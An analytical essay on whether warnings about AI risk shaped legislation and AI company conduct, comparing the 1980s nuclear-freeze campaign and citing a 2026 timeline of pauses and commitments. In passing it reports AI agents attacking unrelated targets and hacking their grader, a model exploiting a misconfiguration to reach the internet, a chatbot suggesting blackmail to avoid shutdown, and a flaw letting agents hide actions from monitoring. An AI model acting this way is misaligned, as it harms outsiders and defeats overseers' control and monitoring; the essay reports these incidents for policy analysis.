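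The dispute over Reagan's "zero option" shows how hard it is to judge what a government's concession means. In the early 1980s, Reagan proposed that both sides give up their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Wittner treats the proposal as a response to public pressure. At an event described in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, the retired arms negotiator Stan Riveles agreed that officials were responding to the movement every day. But he said the administration expected the Soviets to refuse, and made the offer to win public support for deploying its own missiles. Gorbachev later agreed to remove such missiles from Europe, so even an offer made to win public support can become policy if the other side accepts it.

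### How the White House fought back

Reagan's advisers took the freeze seriously enough to organise against it. According to Wittner, the national security adviser Robert McFarlane chaired a group with members from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies, and told officials to travel the country speaking against the freeze. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, though the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets controlled it. Peterson adds that the White House used abortion and school prayer to draw religious conservatives away from the movement.

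These attacks may have hurt the movement's reputation. In a TIME poll from December 1982, 39% of voters agreed with Reagan that foreign Communists had duped the movement's leaders. The share who saw the freeze as a genuine grassroots campaign had fallen from 38% in June to 32%, a change barely outside the margin of error. Over two months, the share who thought the country had enough nuclear weapons fell from 71% to 59%.

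Support for the freeze itself hardly changed. Average support was nearly the same in the six polls Wittner cites from 1982 and the five from 1983. People seem to have kept liking the proposal while trusting its supporters less, so a poll about the freeze alone would not have shown the damage.

### Do disruptive groups help moderate ones?

Freeze leaders worked to keep their movement respectable, and chose St Louis as their headquarters to appeal to Middle America. Other movements have groups that block roads or damage property. These groups may make moderate campaigners look reasonable by contrast, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect, or they may discredit the whole movement.

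Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and threw blood on meat lorries. Its goal was either to reduce cruelty or to end all use of animals for food. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. These were the average levels of support for that moderate group:

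| Goal of the first group | First group used peaceful tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce cruelty | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| End all use of animals for food | 5.12 | 5.17 |

Across both goals, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 SD. The increase was the same size in the second experiment, which was about climate groups. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group fell by about four times as much as support for the moderate group rose.

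The results are less encouraging for AI campaigners who hope that demanding a worldwide halt will make testing and audits look moderate. Making the first group's goal more radical had no reliable effect on support for the moderate group. Radical tactics also appeared to help the moderate group much less when the first group's goal was radical too, although that difference could be due to chance. Simpson and colleagues note that participants read about the two groups moments apart, so they were more likely to contrast them than people would be in ordinary life.

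Evidence from real protests supports the same conclusion. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) polled Britons just before and after a wave of protests by Just Stop Oil, a disruptive climate group. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund finances climate protest, so it has a reason to select favourable studies. The whole country was exposed to the protests at once, so Ostarek's team had no unexposed group for comparison, and other climate news could have contributed to the rise.

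Other researchers found no benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, describes an experiment in which extreme tactics reduced support for the protesters, willingness to join the movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax. More extreme actions caused larger reductions, and a moderate group gained nothing. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in the United Kingdom, neither of which found evidence that disruptive tactics reduced support for the wider movement or its cause.

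Disruptive protesters therefore usually make themselves less popular, while their effect on everyone else is small and uncertain. None of these studies concerned AI. The public knows few AI campaign groups and may not be able to tell moderate ones from radical ones. Opponents can also blur the distinction on purpose. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company's head of global affairs blamed the inflammatory language of "doomers".

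Unpopular protesters can still affect a government. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty conclude that the group made politicians talk about new oil and gas licences and did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's climate target. When the group ended its disruptive protests in 2025, it claimed to have won its demand for a ban on new licences. Politicians may have favoured a ban anyway, so it has yet to be shown that the protests made the difference.

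### What AI campaigners have bought with their money

Donors who worried about AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade persuading universities, think tanks and officials to take extinction seriously. They have recently focused more on the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship for video creators, who had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form.

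Paying popular creators increases reach. All the videos on the British group ControlAI's own YouTube channel received about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration received 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode the group sponsored on the science channel SciShow received 1.8 million.

Views show only that someone started a video, not what they thought or did afterwards. Not all the sponsored videos discuss extinction, and the SciShow host Hank Green says he leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone is "silly". Campaigners could learn more by giving each video its own link to a page for contacting legislators, then counting how many viewers used it. If they randomly chose which creators received funding, they could also compare the audiences of creators who did and didn't make the videos.

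Exaggeration can also help a warning reach more people. The YouTuber Drew Spartz had little success with a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on another detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. A legislator who later read the paper might wonder what else campaigners had exaggerated.

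Meeting legislators directly ensures that the message reaches them, but the effect of the meetings is hard to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that campaigners brief 100 legislators and 40 sign a statement about extinction. Legislators who agree to a briefing are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse, so some of the 40 might have signed if they had only received a letter. Campaigners could estimate the effect of the briefing by taking 200 legislators willing to meet, briefing a random half, and asking all 200 to sign before briefing the rest. If 40 of the briefed legislators signed and 25 of those still waiting did, the briefing would account for about 15 signatures.

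### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence on whether officials changed their minds comes from local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

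Officials also became more pessimistic. In 2022 about as many expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be good as expected it to be bad. A year later 55% expected it to be bad and 22% good. These changes are too large to be due to chance.

It is harder to say what caused these changes. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. The Center for AI Safety released its statement while the second survey was under way. Hatz and colleagues point to ChatGPT but say they can't rule out other influences. The officials' expectations give little sign that fear of extinction was the main reason. Across the two surveys, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation.

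The officials' support may also have had little practical effect. Only 30% thought they were likely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to do so. Officials with no AI decisions to make can support regulation without having to offend a local employer or find money for enforcement.

### Three government responses to AI

The first wave of state AI laws came soon after the 2023 warnings. State legislators introduced 191 AI bills that year, more than five times as many as in 2022, and 14 became law. Bills in Congress rose from 88 to 181. The examples Hatz and colleagues give of the new state laws concern police use of AI, automated profiling, faked political advertisements and groups to study AI. None of the examples deals with dangerous AI systems, though some of the laws should have if warnings of extinction had been the main cause. Warnings may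 have helped by making AI a popular topic, but ChatGPT and visible harms better explain what these laws cover.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, which is much closer to what campaigners want. Months earlier, he had appeared in a widely viewed video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs a non-profit that studies how AI systems evade control. Green had also interviewed Sanders. This contact and the bill's similarity to campaigners' demands make it plausible that warnings shaped the bill, though Sanders may have sought out the campaigners because he was already worried.

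The summer's AI incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, may have affected the timing. Other senators wanted action too. On 16 September, Common Dreams quoted Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, saying the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. But one senator's bill is still far from becoming law. The nuclear freeze failed in the Senate despite having far more public support than a ban on superintelligence has had in polls that offer milder alternatives.

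The White House accord of 29 September 2026 followed many warnings, but it is harder to credit to them. President Trump had called the warnings a hoax, so he is unlikely to have agreed to it because campaigners had convinced him that AI could kill everyone. He may have wanted to reassure voters after the summer's incidents. AI companies also had a reason to prefer a voluntary agreement to an enforceable law. Like Reagan's zero option, the accord may have been a way to reduce pressure for something stronger.

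The accord could still be useful to campaigners. If a company broke a public promise, campaigners could cite that to argue for a binding rule. But the accord could also hurt their cause if legislators decided that it had dealt with the problem.

### The industry's counter-campaign

AI companies and their allies have organised as Reagan's White House did. Super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, now oppose tight restrictions on AI. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump back some of them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. These groups accuse "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, has started his own super PAC and blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI.

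This opposition suggests that companies think regulation is a real possibility. But they also lobby against taxes, liability and rules on data centres, so their spending doesn't show that they fear warnings of extinction in particular. Internal messages in which executives discussed the warnings would be better evidence, comparable to McFarlane's later account of how the White House responded to the freeze.

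Counter-lobbying also makes it harder to measure what warnings achieve. If a warning wins ten votes for a bill and the industry's response takes ten away, the vote won't change and the warning will seem to have had no effect. A strong warning could even leave a bill with fewer votes if it prompted companies to spend more. Merve Hickok, who runs the non-profit Center for AI and Digital Policy, says the money on both sides has polarised the field and left policymakers treating AI safety as something to embrace or resist.

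Campaigners have tried to avoid that split by recruiting allies from both parties. The Future of Life Institute named the conservatives Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, along with Sanders and the left-wing campaigner Ralph Nader, as supporters of a joint declaration in favour of human control of AI and accountability for AI companies. Some of the declaration's supporters don't share the campaigners' fear of extinction. If such a coalition got a law passed, its members might disagree about which warning had led to it.

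### How to tell cause from sequence

A law that follows a warning may have other causes, such as a new AI system that alarmed campaigners and legislators separately. Campaigners may also time a warning for when they expect legislators to act, in which case the prospect of a law helps to cause the warning.

Process tracing can separate some of these possibilities. Researchers follow a decision through drafts, diaries, meeting records and interviews, and compare what they find with what each explanation predicts:

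| Possible cause of an AI law | What the records should contain |
|---|---|
| Warnings of extinction | Sponsors met campaigners before drafting, and the text includes measures the campaigners proposed |
| An AI incident | Drafting began or sped up after the incident, and the text addresses what went wrong |
| Anger over present harms | Constituents wrote about jobs, children or electricity bills, and the text deals with those subjects |
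| Industry interests | Companies supplied wording, or the rules require little that they don't already do |

If a legislator finished drafting a bill before campaigners published a warning, the warning could not have inspired the draft, though it might have helped the bill pass. A private note in which a bill's sponsor says that a briefing changed their mind can be strong evidence that the briefing influenced them. Public statements are weaker evidence, because politicians have reasons to claim that they listened to voters and to hide the influence of companies.

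Comparing states can show what would have happened without a campaign. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that campaigners work in 25 states and the share of those states with an AI safety law rises from 10% to 35% in a year. In 25 similar states without a campaign, it rises from 10% to 25%. The campaign would seem to account for ten points of the 25-point rise. But with so few states, even a gap of about 25 points could be due to chance. Researchers could get more precise results from the votes of thousands of individual legislators, as long as they allowed for legislators in the same state influencing one another.

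Campaigners also tend to choose states where they expect to win, which would make a campaign look more effective than it was. Ideas also spread between governments; Hatz and colleagues note that Seattle's AI guidelines influenced a law in Washington state. If a campaign's success in one state led neighbouring states to copy the law, comparing that state with its neighbours would make the campaign look less effective than it was. Researchers could reduce the first problem by finding states where a campaign had planned to work but lost its funding, and the second by checking whether legislators elsewhere had copied the wording of an earlier law.

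## Have warnings changed what AI companies and their staff do?

Fear of AI has shaped who builds it and how they test it. At Anthropic, the same fear led to both safety research and another company competing to build AI. When AI companies held back in 2026, it was usually after one of their own systems had misbehaved, though earlier warnings may have affected how seriously they took these incidents. In November, however, Anthropic delayed a model without citing any incident.

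### Did warnings speed AI up?

Some critics argue that warning people about AI hastens the danger. To convince someone that AI could destroy humanity, a campaigner first has to convince them that it will become enormously powerful. Some listeners will then decide that careful people should build it before careless ones do. They start or join AI companies, investors fund them, and rivals speed up to keep pace.

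Anthropic fits this account better than most companies. Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company "built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity". The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes human survival depends on his company building superintelligence before less responsible competitors do.

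Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, instead describes the strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

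His career is evidence against the idea that fear drew talent into AI. He joined the field in 2014 because he hoped it would speed up medical research, and was working on its risks by 2016. All seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). They were already building advanced AI, so worry about safety led them to start a new company rather than enter the field.

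The move could still have sped up AI development, because it created a competitor that could raise its own money. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Most of those investors presumably wanted a profit, and some might have put the money into another AI company if Anthropic had not existed.

The usual reply to the criticism is that other people would have built the same systems anyway. Amodei says that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, removing any one of them today would directly delay the most advanced AI by a few months at most. The others might also work more slowly with one fewer competitor, but nobody has a good way to measure that. The small gap between companies today also doesn't show how fast AI would have developed if fewer people had entered the field ten years earlier.

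### Safety jobs, tests and recruits

Warnings may also have given companies reasons to hire safety researchers and test their models. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of one of its responsible practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. If he is right, a warning that makes engineers care about safety can influence even companies whose leaders ignored it.

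The evidence for this is Amodei's own account, and he has reason to think well of his strategy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a safety practice because they think they should. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. One hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, but probably a larger share of those who can train a model.

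Safety teams have also produced work that outsiders can at least partly check. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could match the combined efforts of all participants in its public reward scheme at finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October, nearly three months early. Anthropic judged its own success by comparing the system with reward schemes it had run for its biological weapons filters.

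Warnings are only one possible cause of these changes. Customers want models that follow instructions, and companies want to avoid the bad publicity of a chatbot helping someone make a weapon. Commercial motives explain work on today's products better than they explain research on how to control systems far more capable than people. The problems a company's safety researchers work on are therefore better evidence of the influence of warnings than the number of researchers it employs.

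Safety work can also speed up AI development. A researcher who makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it less dangerous and easier to sell. A small share of Gates's interviewees said that talking about the danger had led them to do something new at work, which is still the clearest evidence that such conversations change careers.

### The order of events in 2026

In 2026, companies faced warnings, incidents and commercial pressure within a few months of one another.

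| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January | Amodei publishes a 20,000-word essay on the risks of AI |
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause if its safeguards are inadequate |
| July | A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacks Hugging Face |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish the letter *Pacing the Frontier* |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose pauses in some of their training |
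| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic over safety |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gets limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
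| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has delayed training its next model |

Events in early 2026 counted against the theory that believing in the danger of AI makes a company cautious. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) describes a public warning from someone who could act on it. Within a month, his company had weakened its main promise to pause. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a promise is hardest to keep when rivals are close behind, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

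OpenAI's later pauses followed incidents. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get online, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company gave this incident as its reason, and the timing supports that.

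Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had attacked real organisations during tests, so here too an incident preceded the changes, although the employees' letter had also appeared by then.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a slightly different case. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its limits in OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI gave up a release without an outsider having to be harmed first, but somebody there had to think the test was worth running and the result serious enough to justify that decision. If earlier warnings helped to make such tests normal, they contributed indirectly to this decision.

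OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company used the time to strengthen its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It might have needed to do this work soon anyway, so part of the cost may only have come earlier than it otherwise would. Shelving a finished model costs more than such a pause, because the company has already paid to train the model and gives up the sales.

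### Did Coxon's resignation or the letter move Amodei?

The Los Angeles Times describes Amodei's September essay as a response to Coxon, who had written four days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two other reasons: AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

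The timing suggests that the resignation was not the main cause. Six days after the essay, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI. They probably did not negotiate this deal in the ten days after Coxon resigned. His resignation may have led Amodei to publish sooner, or to write more bluntly, than he had planned. A dated draft from before 8 September would help settle the question.

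The employees' letter is more likely to have influenced Amodei. It appeared more than six weeks before his essay, early enough to affect it. He linked to the letter's website and described his goal as "pacing the frontier", the letter's title. He did not list the letter among the things that had convinced him, so it may only have given him a popular name for a plan he already had. That would still be a real effect, because staff who had signed the letter could hold him to words they had chosen.

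Older warnings seem to have had less effect. Amodei writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. On his account, he heard the argument for three years without being persuaded to slow down, and changed his mind because models became more capable. Still, he might have taken longer to consider slowing down in 2026 if nobody had proposed it before.

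### How earlier warnings affect the reading of an incident

People can interpret the same incident in different ways. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack and, as Amodei admits, the economic damage was minimal. A manager who had never heard of misaligned AI might have treated it as an ordinary security breach, fixed the vulnerability and carried on.

Amodei took a more serious view because the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. He reasoned that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could do catastrophic damage, and that in six to twelve months a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. People who warn about AI have long described systems that pursue a goal in ways their makers never intended. Someone who knew those warnings would be quicker to see the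 attack as an early example of this.

Anthropic's response to attacks by its model Claude on outsiders shows that a company can choose how to interpret its own incidents. In a letter to Congress, it said the attacks were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests, rather than as evidence that the model had misaligned goals. If misconfiguration was the cause, Anthropic would need to set up its tests properly, but if the model had misaligned goals, it would also need to change how it trained the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes the letter in a critic's list of complaints and notes that the company later walked it back.

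A restraint may therefore depend on both an incident and earlier warnings. Anthropic weakened its pledge in February after years of warnings but no incident. Without those warnings, an incident might have led only to better firewalls. Researchers could test this by having half of a group of executives or engineers read the case for catastrophic risk, then giving the whole group the same account of an attack by AI agents. If those who had read the case were more likely than the others to recommend stopping training rather than fixing the software, the warning would have changed how they interpreted the incident.

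### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The aim was to improve the model's alignment and make its underlying data harder to steal. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that the company was holding back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at spotting misuse.

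If Amodei's account is right, this is the best example from 2026 of a company holding back because of a danger it expected rather than one it had just encountered. Several warnings had come shortly before. On 19 November, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, with Coxon among the speakers, and demanded a ban on using AI to build its own successors. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

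METR had also estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The sequence of events could mean that criticism led the company to act, or that Anthropic's leaders saw the same speed-up in their own data and would have acted anyway.

The delay is small compared with METR's estimate. If the company made no progress for six weeks, then worked at double last year's pace for the other 46, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast over the whole year as it did last year (2 × 46 ÷ 52). The real slowdown is smaller, because Anthropic can improve its existing models while the next one waits. When the shares began trading, Amodei had said that a company able to drive at 200 miles an hour might choose 90, but a six-week delay in a year is equivalent to driving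 at about 177.

But that comparison leaves out competition. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company that loses its lead may also lose customers. The German investor article *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, or about $9.3 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised sales by 10%, an invented figure, a six-week delay would cost about $930 million in sales, which is a lot of money but less than the headline "Anthropic stops training" might suggest.

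Investors did not appear to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An important share index added Anthropic on the same day, which forced funds that track the index to buy its shares, so the rise does not show that the market rewards caution. But it is some evidence against the fear that investors would immediately punish any delay.

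### Do companies gain by warning about their own products?

Executives are the main target of the charge that warnings about AI are marketing. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Saanya Ojha describes and rejects a familiar suspicion that Amodei stokes public fear to protect his market position or slow down competitors. Freedom Bunker reports a related charge that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made after the November essay. He argued that strict rules would keep new competitors out because only established companies can afford the necessary lawyers.

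A company can issue the same warning out of self-interest or sincere concern, so its statements can't show which motive it has. Its actions are better evidence. If the warnings were only a sales technique, we would expect the company to talk about the danger of future AI, support rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, play down its own failures, and avoid costly restraints. We would expect a sincere company to sometimes lose money for safety and to accept rules and inspections that could embarrass it.

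Anthropic has done some of both. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defends the company by citing its decisions to delay its Mythos model, refuse to sell to Chinese-owned companies and give 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that such choices came at substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations sometimes forced the company to make them. He contrasts them with a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. The letter that blamed misconfigured tests also fits the cynical reading, since it played down one of Anthropic's own failures.

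By the end of November, Amodei was proposing rules less convenient for his company. He wanted states to remain free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and AI companies to remain liable for harm even if they had obeyed the rules. A firm interested only in shutting out competitors would have little reason to propose that. But an essay places no burden on Anthropic until legislators act on it, and it would be more convincing if Anthropic's lobbyists spent their time and money on the same proposals.

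METR's report is hard to interpret. Anthropic invited the researchers in and let them publish an unflattering finding two weeks before its shares began trading, but investors might have been pleased to learn that the company was working twice as fast. Anthropic's warning to investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks" is weak evidence about its motives, because companies that sell shares have legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong.

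Warnings from employees are harder to explain as marketing. Anthropic's staff hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, though individual holdings must vary widely. Employees who call for slower progress are asking for something that could reduce their own wealth. Coxon also attacked his former employer by name, which a company would not ask for as advertising.

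The best evidence would come from decisions that companies never meant to publicise. Records of executives delaying a model for safety and telling nobody would be strong evidence against the view that the warnings are marketing. Messages showing that they chose frightening language because it attracted investors would support that view.

### Which commitments still held in December

By the first days of December 2026, the companies had kept some commitments only in part, while others were too new to judge.

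| Commitment | Position in early December |
|---|---|
| Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were inadequate | Dropped in February |
| Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like an employee's | Begun, with limits |
| OpenAI would pause training of its most capable models while it improved security | Ended on 1 October |
| Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones | On trial |
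| Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model until at least January | In force |

OpenAI says it strengthened its defences before it resumed training, so ending the pause did not break its promise. But most of the evidence that it had solved the problem came from OpenAI itself. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments and tests in which OpenAI's own models tried to escape from them. Separately, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

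The commitment to outside evaluators has survived best, partly because Anthropic also promised something similar in the White House accord. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving access. Under the terms reported in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees can see nearly everything Anthropic's own risk team sees, except users' data, legal material and details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't stop them from publishing, but can require them to black out information in categories agreed beforehand.

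Mowshowitz thinks the promise has "not entirely survived contact with reality", since companies have trade secrets to protect and full access is expensive and annoying. Companies can also have good reasons for redactions. When Anthropic removed details from METR's report on Anthropic's speed, Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that other companies could have learned from those details how to go faster. But outsiders can't tell whether a redaction hides dangerous information or an embarrassing fact.

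Companies now say they need shared rules because holding back alone makes them less competitive. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people until developers show they can monitor it. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause. Its leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked other developers to promise the same. Such a promise will be hard to enforce, because a company that goes ahead can always say it expects to stay in control.

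Having shareholders could also make it harder for Anthropic to keep its promises. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, explains that a trust set up to protect the company's mission can appoint four of its seven directors. All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, warns that founders and employees could therefore join forces against the trust in a dispute over delaying a model. Amodei has said that the current delay will continue past January if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety, which leaves the company to judge whether that progress is enough.
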